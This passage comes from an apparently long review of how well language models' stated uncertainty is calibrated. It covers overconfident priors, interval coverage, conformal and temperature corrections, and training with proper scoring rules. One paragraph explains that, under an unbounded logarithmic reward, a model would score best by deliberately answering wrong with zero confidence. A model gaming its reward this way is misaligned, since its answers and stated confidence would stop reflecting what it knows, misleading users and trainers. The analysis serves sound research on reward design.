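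The same approach could work for intervals. A researcher could ask a model for a distribution of demand for a vaccine and, in a separate conversation, ask how many doses to order. If the orders matched true demand better than the stated distributions could explain, the model would have used information that those distributions left out.

### Forecasts without beliefs

One reply is that a forecast can be useful whether or not it is a belief. A computer model of the atmosphere has no beliefs about air pressure, but Gneiting and Raftery could rescale the spread of its runs and score the result. A language model's forecasts can be useful in the same way. All three measures compare a distribution with what happened, so neither they nor a finding of overconfidence requires the distribution to come from a mind.

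Gong and Castro Fernandez's tuned prior supports this reply. It did much better than GPT-4o's stated standard deviations, although most of its spread came from a width the researchers chose.

The source of the spread still affects what a user can learn from it. If a model states a spread of 0.1 for nearly every correlation, multiplying by 3.3 would make the average width about right, but it wouldn't show which guesses are least reliable. A spread that reflected the model's own uncertainty would be wider for obscure columns than for familiar ones, so a user could tell which answers to check first.

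A correction may also stop working when the question changes. Gong and Castro Fernandez advise choosing the width again after any change to the model, the prompt or the type of correlation. That requires known answers to compare with, which a user may not have when asking about something nobody has measured.

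## Whether overconfidence is what misleads users most

Gong and Castro Fernandez warn that an overconfident prior can mislead experts with false surprises. A wrong best guess can also mislead people, and an interval can be too wide to act on. Which failure does the most harm depends on how people use the distribution.

### Flagging results outside the interval

An analyst could flag every correlation that falls outside a prior's 95% interval. The coverage figures for the four priors in the correlation study show how many of the 2,096 pairs the analyst would flag using each prior.

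| Prior | Coverage | Correlations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, stated in words | 49.1% | 1,067 |
| Token probabilities, standard rule | 59.9% | 841 |
| Token probabilities, tuned width | 89.2% | 226 |
| Uniform | 92.3% | 161 |
| A perfectly calibrated prior | 95% | 105 |

The Gaussian prior is the best case for the claim that overconfidence misleads users most. It flags half the collection, so the analyst learns almost nothing from a flag. Checking every flag at ten minutes each would take about 178 hours, compared with about 17 hours for a calibrated prior.

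The uniform prior flags only 161 pairs, but that short list isn't necessarily a good one, because it contains only correlations stronger than 0.95, which are often trivial. Wider intervals also miss real surprises. GPT-4o's typical error was roughly 0.33, so an interval based on it extends about 0.65 on either side of the guess. If the model guessed a correlation of 0.7 between temperature and ice cream sales and the data showed 0.1, the analyst would want to know, but the result would not be flagged. Only better guesses can reduce false alarms without missing more surprises.

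### Ranking by surprise

The analyst could instead ignore the 95% threshold and read the 100 most surprising results. If every prior is a bell curve with the same spread, the most surprising result is the one furthest from the model's guess. Making every spread three times too small then changes the surprise scores but not their order. GPT-4o's stated priors are close to this case, because about three-quarters of them have a standard deviation of 0.1.

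When the spreads differ, shrinking them all by the same factor can change the order in which results rank by information content. Suppose one result is 0.15 from a guess with a spread of 0.1, and another is 0.20 from a guess with a spread of 0.2. Their information content is −0.26 and −0.19, so the second is slightly more surprising. Halving both spreads raises these values to 2.42 and 0.62, which makes the first more surprising. Ranking by scaled error, the distance divided by the stated spread, avoids this problem.

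Overconfidence causes problems when it is uneven, with some spreads much too small and others about right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, but most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. The study concerns how sure models are that they are right, but if stated spreads follow the same pattern, the correlations that are hardest to predict will fill the top of the list, whether or not they are interesting.

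Gong and Castro Fernandez tested four ways of ranking correlations on data from Chicago. An earlier system had computed 40,538 correlations from the city's public datasets, and experts had marked 15 as worth investigating. One of these linked the density of bike docks to the wealth of the area. Gong and Castro Fernandez mixed the 15 with 100 correlations drawn at random and ranked all 115 in each of the four ways.

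| Ranking | Expert choices in the top 10 | Average rank of expert choices |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned prior, most surprising first | 8 | 21.5 |
| Trained RoBERTa model, least expected first | 6 | 30.9 |
| Random order | 1.3 (expected) | 58.0 |
| Strongest correlation first | 0 | 95.4 |

The tuned prior did well, with a precision of 0.80 in the top ten. But the test doesn't show that overconfidence misleads experts, because it left out both overconfident priors. Ranking the same 115 correlations with the Gaussian and standard-rule priors would supply the missing comparison.

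The result is also less impressive than it looks. Listing the strongest correlations first gave the experts' choices an average rank of 95.4 out of 115, so listing the weakest first would have given them 20.6, slightly better than the tuned prior's average. The experts' 15 choices would also be much harder to find among all 40,538 correlations than among these 115. The tuned prior's top 15 contained nine expert choices and six of the 100 random correlations. If 6% of the full collection ranked as high, an analyst would have to read about 2,400 correlations to find those nine.

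### Combining a prior with data

Suppose a model's best guess is off by 0.5, and a small study measures the same quantity with a standard error of 0.2. The usual way to combine them is a weighted average. If the prior's stated spread is $\sigma$ and the standard error of the data is $s$, the weight on the prior is

$$w=\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

With a stated spread of 0.1, the prior gets 80% of the weight, and the combined estimate is off by 0.4 on average. With a spread of 0.4, the prior gets 20% of the weight and the average error is 0.1. The narrow prior also makes the wrong answer look certain, because the combined estimate has a stated spread of only 0.09 and the truth is more than four spreads away.

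The table compares the typical (root mean squared) errors of this bad guess and a good one, after adding the random error in the data.

| Stated spread of the prior | Guess off by 0.5 | Guess off by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| No prior | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If a prior is too wide, the user loses at most roughly the benefit it could have added. As its spread grows, its weight falls towards zero and the estimate approaches what the data alone would give. With the good guess, the most a user can lose from too wide a spread is the difference between 0.09 and 0.20. The loss from a prior that is too narrow has no such limit, because its weight approaches 100% as its spread shrinks, and the user is left with the model's error, however large it is.

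The narrow prior still gives the best result in the table when its guess is good. Zou and Liu derive the point at which a prior becomes worse than no prior. If the guess is off by $d$, this happens when

$$d^2>s^2+2\sigma^2$$

Slight overconfidence is safe, because a prior whose error is at most 1.4 times its stated spread does not make estimates worse than the data alone would, at any sample size. GPT-4o's stated priors for correlations are well past this limit, with a typical error of about 0.33 and a usual spread of 0.1. For correlations near zero, such a prior would start to make estimates worse at about 12 observations. With 100 observations, the typical error would be 0.17 with the prior and 0.10 without it.

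### An audit of priors for regression

Zou and Liu used real data to test whether priors from language models improve predictions. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for a mean and standard deviation for each regression coefficient, combined these priors with small samples, and measured the prediction error on held-out data. They compared each result with the best result from several conventional priors, which are centred on zero, so the starting estimate for each coefficient is no effect.

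| Dataset | Change in prediction error with 20 observations |
|---|---|
| New York house sales, 2026 | 5.8% lower |
| California housing, partly simulated | 3.2% lower |
| Diabetes | 0.8% lower |
| California housing, real | About 25% higher |

The New York figure comes from Gemini's prior and the others from Claude's. The New York houses sold in May and June 2026, so Gemini couldn't have memorised the sales, although it may have remembered older patterns in house prices. The advantage of Gemini's prior was gone by 100 observations. The bad result for real Californian housing depends on a few extreme houses. Without them, Claude's prior did better than the conventional ones.

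On 18 further datasets chosen by a fixed rule, the model's centres reduced the error by 1.7% to 7.4% in six cases and increased it by 8.8% to 57% in four. They made little difference in the other eight. Nearly all of these tests used only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so they provide little evidence about stronger models.

When Zou and Liu repeated or reworded the prompt, the errors in different answers had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. The correlations were nearly as high when they switched from one company's model to the other's. Much of this comes from a common mistake about what the question means. A regression coefficient measures a feature's effect with the other features held fixed, but the models tended to report the effect of each feature alone. For example, houses with more bedrooms usually cost more, partly because they are larger, but the effect of an extra bedroom with floor area held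 fixed may be close to zero. Removing this mistake reduced the correlation between the models' errors from at least 0.96 to between 0.09 and 0.78 on the datasets where it applied.

Shared errors make it dangerous to pool answers as if they were independent. One common method multiplies the $K$ stated densities together. If every answer has the same spread $\sigma$, the pooled spread is

$$\sigma_{\text{pool}}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{K}}$$

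Suppose 20 answers each state a spread of 0.3, and all are 0.3 too high. Each answer is one spread from the truth, which is an ordinary error. Pooling the answers as if their errors were independent reduces the spread to 0.07, which puts the truth 4.5 spreads away. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.95, the 20 answers contain about as much information as 1.05 independent ones. Asking more times makes this worse, because the pooled interval keeps shrinking around the same wrong value and its coverage falls towards zero. The user creates this overconfidence by pooling the answers, even if each one was calibrated. Zou and Liu recommend a mixture instead, which keeps the spread of the individual answers.

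Zou and Liu drew the true coefficients at random before asking for priors, to see what happens when a model centres its priors on useless guesses. With 20 observations, the average information content of Claude's prior was 0.095 nats worse than that of a conventional prior with a standard deviation of 1.

They then kept the model's centre but let the data choose the spread. Their method picks the spread $\tau$ that makes the observed data most probable, which satisfies

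$$\tau^2=\frac{\lVert\text{fitted coefficients}-\text{model's guesses}\rVert^2}{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is roughly the number of coefficients that the data can determine. If the data pull the estimates far from the model's guesses, the prior widens and loses influence. This cut the harm about four-fold, from 0.095 to 0.023 nats. The four-fold figure depends on the comparison, because the conventional prior happened to suit the random coefficients very well. Against a much wider conventional prior, letting the data choose the spread left no harm at all.

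The real datasets showed a similar benefit. On air quality data, the increase in error fell from 17.5% to 4.3%. Zou and Liu attached descriptions to the wrong columns in a dataset on the energy efficiency of buildings, where the column names have no meaning. The prior with the model's own spread was then up to 53% worse than the conventional prior, while the prior with the data's spread was at most 8.6% worse. On the three datasets where the model's guesses were useful, its own spread was only 0.5% to 2.5% better. So the error began with a wrong centre, but most of it arose because the stated spread gave that centre too much weight.

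Coverage, however, was not a good guide to this harm to predictions. After combining prior and data, 90% intervals for the coefficients contained the truth 60% to 81% of the time with the model's own spread, but only 33% to 71% of the time with a spread chosen using the data. Choosing the spread from the data therefore limited the damage to predictions but produced more overconfident intervals for the coefficients. This is possible because errors in related coefficients can cancel out in a prediction.

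### Searching for surprise

Automated discovery systems use surprise to decide what to investigate next. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proposes a hypothesis about a dataset, writes and runs code to test it, and then looks for related hypotheses wherever the results were surprising given the model's predictions. If overconfidence creates false surprises, such a system could waste all its tests on them.

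The system measures belief by asking GPT-4o several times whether a hypothesis is true, before and after showing it the results. If $k$ of $n$ answers are "true", the average belief is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. When all the answers are "true", 20 answers give an average belief of 95% and 200 give 99.5%. Raising the belief this way repeats the pooling mistake, since asking the same model again adds little evidence about the hypothesis.

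But overconfidence doesn't necessarily create more surprises in this system, and can even hide one. The system adds the answers from after the test to those from before, and records a surprise if this moves the average belief across 50%. Suppose 12 of 20 answers are "true" before the test and 5 of 20 are "true" afterwards. The average falls from 59% to 43%, which counts as a surprise. If all 20 answers had been "true" before the test, the same 5 afterwards would leave the average at 62%, and the system would record no surprise.

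People with postgraduate degrees in science and engineering agreed that 67% of the results the system identified as surprising were surprising. When the system instead searched for results that GPT-4o directly labeled surprising, they agreed about only 11% of them.

Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) found a different source of false surprises in a follow-up, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*. The system judged every hypothesis against the model's original beliefs, even when earlier tests had already made the result likely. When the researchers showed the model up to 25 related findings before asking for its prior, the number of surprises fell by about 37% on net. Of the original surprises, 53.5% disappeared, but new ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared. Experts judged that earlier findings substantially implied 13 of 44 supposed surprises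 in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

These false surprises came from outdated beliefs, and widening the priors would not have added the missing findings. Rewarding the search only for results that were still surprising after the update barely changed how many such results it found. The search found about 31% more of them once the system also skipped duplicates, avoided hypotheses that earlier results had largely settled, and looked for less familiar ones. Neither study varied how confident the priors were, so the effect of overconfidence on such systems remains untested.

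### How people read intervals and confident answers

People often prefer narrow intervals. In one study in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) told participants that the United Nations had 159 members in 1987 and asked them to rank two estimates of that number, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300, by preference. About 90% preferred the first, although only the second contained the answer.

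This shows that people value precision, but not that the narrow interval misled anyone, because the participants knew the answer. Choosing the narrow interval was also defensible. If both were 90% intervals, the narrow one would have an interval score of 190 and the wide one 250, and lower scores are better. At the 95% level, the narrow one would score 370 and the wide one would be better.

Readers may also not take the stated confidence level literally. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, suggest that people use an interval's width to show roughly how large an error to expect. They asked 43 people for 95% intervals on general knowledge questions, and only 43% of the intervals contained the answer. But the typical error was about as large as the interval was wide, so a reader who judged the likely error by the width would have been about right, even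 though relying on the 95% would have badly misled them.

Readers are misled more if they use narrowness to choose between advisers. *Inferring accuracy for judges and items* found that people who gave narrower intervals were less likely to include the right answer. However, advisers don't seem to lose influence by admitting uncertainty. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) found in 12 experiments with 17,615 participants that people followed numerical advice at least as often when it came with a 75% or 95% interval as when it came without one.

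Confident wording has a clearer effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers and explanations from three language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. On multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They trusted answers more when the explanations began with "I am sure" or were longer, even though the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

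The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the readers could, so part of the problem was that the default explanations didn't convey the models' uncertainty. Matching the wording to the token probabilities made readers' trust more accurate but didn't improve their own answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose another they were right only 33% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps little when the reader has no better one, though it might have helped more if readers could have looked the answer up or left the question blank.

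*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages (2025)* argues that measuring calibration isn't enough to understand the risk, because the harm depends on how people respond. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared overconfidence with underconfidence. Participants guessed which city a photo showed, saw an AI's suggestion and confidence score, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

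| AI's average confidence | Suggestions adopted | Gain in participants' accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40.5% | 6.5 |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 11.9 |
| 80% (overconfident) | 69.6% | 7.2 |

Overconfidence led people to accept more wrong suggestions, and underconfidence led them to reject more right ones. Each lowered accuracy by about 5 points. With 42 people in each group, the 0.7-point difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Only about a quarter of participants noticed either problem. In a second experiment, telling people about the miscalibration helped most of them recognise it, but they lost trust in the AI's suggestions and their results didn't improve significantly.

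A confidence score that is 10 points too high is a mild fault compared with a 95% interval that contains the truth half the time. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested something closer to the second fault. They asked 991 people to forecast six numbers, such as the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble, with help from an AI assistant. They instructed one group's assistant to forecast carefully and another's to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before. The control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

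People with the overconfident assistant had 28% lower errors than the control group, which used a weaker model, and people with the careful assistant had 24% lower errors. The overconfident assistant came out ahead only because of one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Without that question, the reductions were 29% with the overconfident assistant and 41% with the careful one. The study doesn't isolate the effect of overconfidence, because the instructions also made the overconfident assistant's guesses worse. When asked directly, it overestimated the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea by 471%, compared with 20% for the careful assistant. Schoenegger and colleagues also scored only people's best guesses, not how certain they were.

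*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know" (2026)* found that people with access to AI advice became more confident and less willing to withhold judgment, even when the advice was wrong. In its second study, access to advice reduced the share of questions on which people withheld judgment by about 16 percentage points and the share they got right by about 18 points. Higher stakes made no clear difference to either effect. Less confident advice might have reduced the harm, and correct advice would have prevented it.

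### Intervals too wide to act on

The hospital from the earlier example orders enough vaccine to meet the upper end of a model's 95% interval, which is the best policy if each missing dose is 39 times as bad as an unused one. The model forecasts demand of 1,000 doses, and actual demand has a standard deviation of 100. The table shows the hospital's average loss, measured in unused doses, for three stated spreads. In the last column, actual demand averages 1,200, so the forecast is also too low.

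| Stated spread | Doses ordered | Cost if the forecast is right on average | Cost if it is 200 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,049 | 853 | 6,003 |
| 100 | 1,196 | 234 | 1,673 |
| 400 | 1,784 | 784 | 584 |

When the forecast's centre is correct, a spread four times too small costs about as much as one four times too large. A forecast with the correct spread of 100 but a centre 200 too low is worse than either, and costs twice as much as the narrow interval. If a missing dose costs only 10 times as much as an unused one and the hospital keeps the same policy, the narrow interval with the correct centre costs 270 and the wide one still costs 784.

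A low forecast with a narrow interval gives by far the worst result. Widening the interval would help a great deal, but it isn't always practical. For the US health percentages that models guessed far too low, a wide enough interval would span about 45 percentage points, which a health service could hardly plan around.

### Where the claim holds

Overconfidence is the main danger when someone applies a fixed rule to a stated interval, such as flagging every result outside it. It is also a serious danger when someone combines a prior with a small amount of data, but mainly when the model's guess is wrong too. Users can reduce the harm without a better model by ranking results instead of flagging them in the first case, and by letting the data set the prior's spread in the second.

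The claim that overconfidence misleads users most doesn't hold for ranking when the spreads are all too small by a similar factor, or for decisions that depend only on the best guess. In the only direct comparison, which used confidence in single answers, overconfidence and underconfidence did about equal harm to people who read a model's answer and then decided for themselves. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with intervals for an unknown number, giving different groups the same best guesses with intervals that are too narrow, correct or too wide.

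## Whether the intervals can be corrected

If a model's stated spreads are always too small by about the same factor, a researcher can measure that factor on questions with known answers and widen new intervals by it. Gong and Castro Fernandez argue that GPT-4o's tendency to misstate its uncertainty stays stable as long as the model, prompt and task stay the same, so a single number can correct it. Hobor and colleagues also conclude that researchers can correct overconfidence afterwards.

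The opposing view is that wider intervals hide missing knowledge, which only better models or different training can supply. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that rescaling a stated confidence doesn't change how the model produces it. Qin and Andriushchenko take the better coverage of newer models as a sign that general capability gains at least partly carry over to calibration, but none of the models they tested reached the nominal level.

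### Tuning one width

The simplest correction is the tuned prior for correlations, which uses one smoothing width chosen on 300 known pairs. Its 95% intervals still reached only 89.2% coverage, which could have several causes.

The width that gives the best information content does not always give the right coverage. In the earlier example, the model's typical error was 0.1 on half the questions and 0.5 on the other half, and the best constant spread was 0.36. The 95% intervals therefore extend 0.71 on either side of the guess. They contain nearly all the easy answers but only 84% of the hard ones, so overall coverage is 92%.

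The cut-off at 1 also reduces coverage somewhat. If GPT-4o put all its probability on 0.9, the smoothed 95% interval would end at about 0.985, because 2.5% of the probability must lie above it. A true correlation of 0.99 would then count as a miss, even though the guess was good.

The 300 pairs may also have been easier than the benchmark. Gong and Castro Fernandez drew them at random but sampled most of the benchmark evenly across the range from −1 to 1. If GPT-4o's errors were smaller on the random pairs, the best width for those pairs would be too small for the benchmark. A researcher who cares most about coverage could instead choose the width that gives 95% coverage on the known pairs and accept slightly worse information content.

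### Conformal correction step by step

Conformal correction directly targets coverage, and it works with any model that can produce an interval. Suppose a model produces 80% intervals for four correlations whose true values we know.

| Best guess | Stated interval | True value | Distance outside the interval | Error divided by interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
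| 0.20 | 0.00 to 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| −0.30 | −0.50 to −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.25 |

Epstein and colleagues add a constant to each end of the interval. They calculate how far each true value lies outside its interval, with a negative distance if it lies inside. They then sort the $n$ distances and take the $k$th smallest, where

$$k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$$

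and the brackets mean rounding up. With four known answers and an 80% level, $k$ is 4, so the correction is the largest distance, 0.30. A new interval from 0.60 to 0.80 becomes 0.30 to 1.10, or 0.30 to 1.00 after the cut-off.

This works because, if the new question comes from the same source as the four known ones, each of the five distances is equally likely to be the largest. The new question's distance is therefore the largest only one time in five, and the rest of the time the widened interval contains the truth. This holds for any shape of distribution and any model, however bad its original intervals were.

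Hobor and colleagues scale each interval instead. They divide each error by the full width of the stated interval, choose a ratio $q$ by the same rule, and replace a new interval from $l$ to $u$ with

$$\hat{r}-q(u-l)\quad\text{to}\quad\hat{r}+q(u-l)$$

In the example, $q$ is 1.5. The interval from 0.60 to 0.80 becomes 0.40 to 1.00, and the wider interval from 0.00 to 0.40 becomes −0.40 to 0.80. Hobor and colleagues chose this form because their questions ranged from proportions to values in the thousands, so no single constant would suit them all. It also preserves any information in the interval widths about which questions are harder. If the model gives the same width every time, as GPT-4o mostly did for correlations, the two forms give almost the same result.

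### Correct coverage at the price of width

In the study by Epstein and colleagues, coverage was nearly perfect after the correction for all three commercial models. The interval score, where lower is better, also improved.

| Nominal level | GPT-4o-mini before | GPT-4o-mini after | Average reduction, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27.92 | 20.78 | 25% |
| 95% | 55.58 | 42.68 | 28% |
| 99% | 237.57 | 108.98 | 59% |

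The scores also allow a rough estimate of the corrected intervals' width. When coverage equals the nominal level, a share $\alpha$ of the intervals miss, and each miss adds $2/\alpha$ times its distance to the score, so the average score is the average width plus twice the average distance of the misses. For GPT-4o-mini at the 90% level, this average is about 21. If the scores are in powers of ten and the remaining misses are 5 powers of ten outside on average, the intervals are about 11 powers of ten wide. The answer to one of the questions, the force on a tennis ball served at 120 mph, is about 1,000 newtons. An interval of that width around the right answer would run from 0.003 to 300 million newtons.

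At the 99% level the total is 109, so either the intervals or the remaining misses must be very large. With 500 calibration questions, whose answers are known, the correction at this level is the fifth-largest distance. A few very bad answers therefore determine the width for every question, including those the model answers well.

This supports the view that correction can hide ignorance, because the corrected 99% claim is true even though the interval may give the user almost no information. The lower interval score shows only that the original intervals were worse.

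Hobor and colleagues also report coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and dataset. They used 30% of the answers in each group for calibration, at most 30 answers. With 30 answers, the rule at the 95% level uses the largest ratio, so the widening of all the other intervals depends on a single question. Coverage averages about 97% over many such draws, but about 4% of groups would have true coverage below 90%.

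Their advice to collect at least 15 known answers per group sets the minimum too low. With 15 answers, the rule for a 95% interval uses the 16th-smallest ratio, which doesn't exist. Using the largest of the 15 guarantees only 93.75% coverage on average. A 95% interval needs at least 19 known answers, and a 99% interval needs at least 99.

The reported amount of widening also appears to be too small by a factor of two. Hobor and colleagues found that $q$ was typically between 2 and 5, and say that the intervals must become 2 to 5 times as wide. But under their formula, the new interval extends $q$ full widths of the old one on each side, so it is $2q$ times as wide, or 4 to 10 times. In the small example above, a ratio of 1.5 tripled the width. The published factor would be right only if their program divides by half the width, contrary to the formula.

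The coverage results fit the larger factor somewhat better. If the intervals missed only because they were too narrow, they would have to be 3.4 to 17 times as wide. Intervals around guesses that tend to err in one direction would need less widening. The code is public, so anyone could check this.

The difference matters to a user. Suppose a model says that 18% of Americans have a particular health condition, with an interval from 15% to 21%, and $q$ is 4. The formula gives a corrected interval of 0% to 42%. Using half-widths instead gives 6% to 30%, which excludes 40.3%, the median true value for the health questions in the study.

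Other conformal methods face the same trade-off between coverage and width. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) put 90% intervals around the scores that language models give when they grade text. Two of the methods consistently fell short of 90% coverage on one dataset. Two others reached it, but their intervals were much wider than those of the other methods, spanning more than 3 points on another dataset.

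### What an average guarantee leaves out

The conformal guarantee applies to average coverage over all questions. In the example with errors of 0.1 and 0.5, a model that states the same width every time would need intervals extending 0.82 on either side of the guess to reach 95% coverage. These would contain all the easy answers and 90% of the hard ones. Reaching 95% in each group would take intervals extending 0.20 for the easy questions and 0.98 for the hard ones, so the corrected intervals are too wide for the easy questions and too narrow for the hard ones. Scaling does better only if the model already states wider intervals for harder questions.

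The guarantee also depends on known answers to similar questions. In Renda and colleagues' study, the stated spread was too large for jobs and too small for company finance. A correction learned from the jobs questions would leave the finance intervals too narrow and could narrow them further, because the constant it adds is negative when most of the original intervals are too wide. Hobor and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each dataset, so their results don't show whether a correction fitted on one subject would work on another.

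Widening an interval can't correct a guess in the wrong direction. Suppose a model guesses that a correlation is −0.4, with an interval from −0.6 to −0.2, and the true value is 0.2. Extending the interval by 0.5 at each end makes it contain the true value, but the guess is still negative.

### Temperature scaling

When token probabilities are available, a researcher can flatten them by raising the temperature $T$:

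$$p_T(v)=\frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_w p(w)^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model gives the exponents 12, 13 and 14 probabilities of 5%, 90% and 5%. A temperature of 2 changes these to 16%, 68% and 16%. The order stays the same, so 13 is still the most likely value. Epstein and colleagues describe choosing the temperature that gives the best interval score on their training questions, but they don't report the effect of this adjustment separately.

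The clearest recent evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Jais-adapted-7B-chat, on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic medical questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy initially ranged from 0.24 to 0.49. Temperature scaling, with one temperature for each model and language, reduced the gap by 82% to 93%.

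For Jais in Arabic, this good calibration was almost useless. The model was right 31% of the time, and after scaling it gave nearly every question a confidence of around 30%. A right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Conformal correction had a similar result. It produced sets of options that contained the right answer 90% of the time, as intended, but the sets held 89% of the options on average. Sets chosen at random would need to hold 90% of the options to achieve the same coverage.

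Qwen had more information about the English questions, and the correction preserved it. Its sets held 63% of the options, and its error rate on the 20% of questions where it was most confident was 9.8% instead of 43.9%. In both cases the correction made the stated confidence accurate, but the usefulness of the result depended on how much information the model had.

The table shows which of the three measures each correction can change.

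| Correction | Sign accuracy | Information content | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning the smoothing width | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Conformal correction | No | Only if someone fits a curve to the new interval | Yes, to the nominal level on average |
| Temperature scaling | Rarely | Yes | Yes |

### Training with proper scoring rules

Training can change all three measures, because it can improve the guesses as well as the spread. Companies usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a model answers many questions and the training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. A common reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model loses nothing by claiming to be certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked the model to state a confidence $q$ as well, and used the reward

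$$c-(q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, claiming certainty earns −0.40 on average and stating 30% earns 0.09. If the stated confidence is honest, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average, so the model also does best by giving its most likely answer.

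Damani and colleagues rejected the logarithmic score for this purpose because it has no limit. With that score, an honest answer would earn on average

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

An answer with a 50% chance of being right scores −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero scores 0. The model would therefore score best by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger reward for correctness would lower this threshold but never remove it.

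This objection to the logarithmic score applies only when the model chooses the answer it will be scored on. If the question fixes the event or the number, the model can't make its task easier by choosing a bad answer.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. After their training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%). The benefit only partly carried over to six other sets of questions, where the gap was 0.21 compared with 0.46.

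They also tried a more elaborate external correction, training a second model to judge the ordinary model's answers. This reduced the gap nearly as much, to 0.07 on the original type of question and 0.24 on the others. But on those other questions, the model trained with the Brier score was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the second model. Temperature scaling of a single confidence value could not have produced this improvement, because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence.

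*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to three answers at once, each with its own confidence. One medical example gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. On medical questions, the confidence that at least one answer was right was off by 0.02 on average, compared with 0.13 without the Brier score. On hard factual questions it was still off by 0.44. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, which left no probability that all three were wrong, even though the right answer was among them less than 30% of the time.

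In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to forecast whether events in the news would happen, and compared five proper scoring rules as rewards. They trained it on 7,076 questions and tested it on 965 others. The table shows results for the untrained model and for the model trained with each of the two best-known rules.

| Reward | Gap between confidence and outcomes | Brier score | Chance of ranking an event that happened above one that didn't |
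|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.110 | 0.186 | 72.5% |
| Logarithmic | 0.043 | 0.165 | 74.1% |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.165 | 75.1% |

The logarithmic reward gave the best calibration of the five. Turtel and colleagues limited its penalty by treating every probability below 0.1% as 0.1%, so its score was also bounded. Small differences between the rules may be due to chance, since most had only one training run.

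Calibration improved much more than ranking, so a simple external correction might have produced a good part of the gain. Turtel and colleagues compared their models only with the uncorrected original. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), recommends comparing such training with an external correction given the same data and computing power, because otherwise training may get credit for improvements that a simpler method could achieve.

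The survey also reports that one external correction did better than models trained specifically for forecasting. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes this method, which trains another language model on the outcomes of yes or no questions and, in one version, on human forecasts. This does much more than change the scale, and may add knowledge that the original model lacked.

### Training on numbers

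These training results are all for right-or-wrong answers or yes-or-no events. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) used the continuous ranked probability score as the reward for predicting unknown numbers. The model gives 12 answers to the same question, and each answer earns credit according to how much worse the whole set's score would be without it.

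In their example, the true value is 5 and the answers are 3, 4 and 8. The set scores 0.89, where lower is better. It would score 1.25 without the 8 and 1.00 without the 3. The 8 earns more credit than the 3, although it is further from the true value, because it is the only answer that is too high. A reward based on each answer's squared error would favour the 3 and push all the answers together.

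Park and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-4B on five datasets, which covered the speed and memory use of computer programs and three properties of molecules. They used the spread of 32 answers as the model's uncertainty and rescaled it the same way for every training method. After this rescaling, the coverage of the 90% intervals was off by an average of 3 percentage points with the new reward, 15 points after ordinary training on example answers, and 42 points with the squared-error reward.

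Every method had the same correction and large differences in coverage remained, which is the best evidence that correction alone is not enough. The likely reason is that the squared-error reward made the answers nearly identical, and multiplying a spread close to zero by a constant does little to widen the intervals. But the correction rescaled the variance, which doesn't target coverage directly. Conformal correction would have brought all three methods close to 90% coverage on average, and they would have differed in interval width instead.
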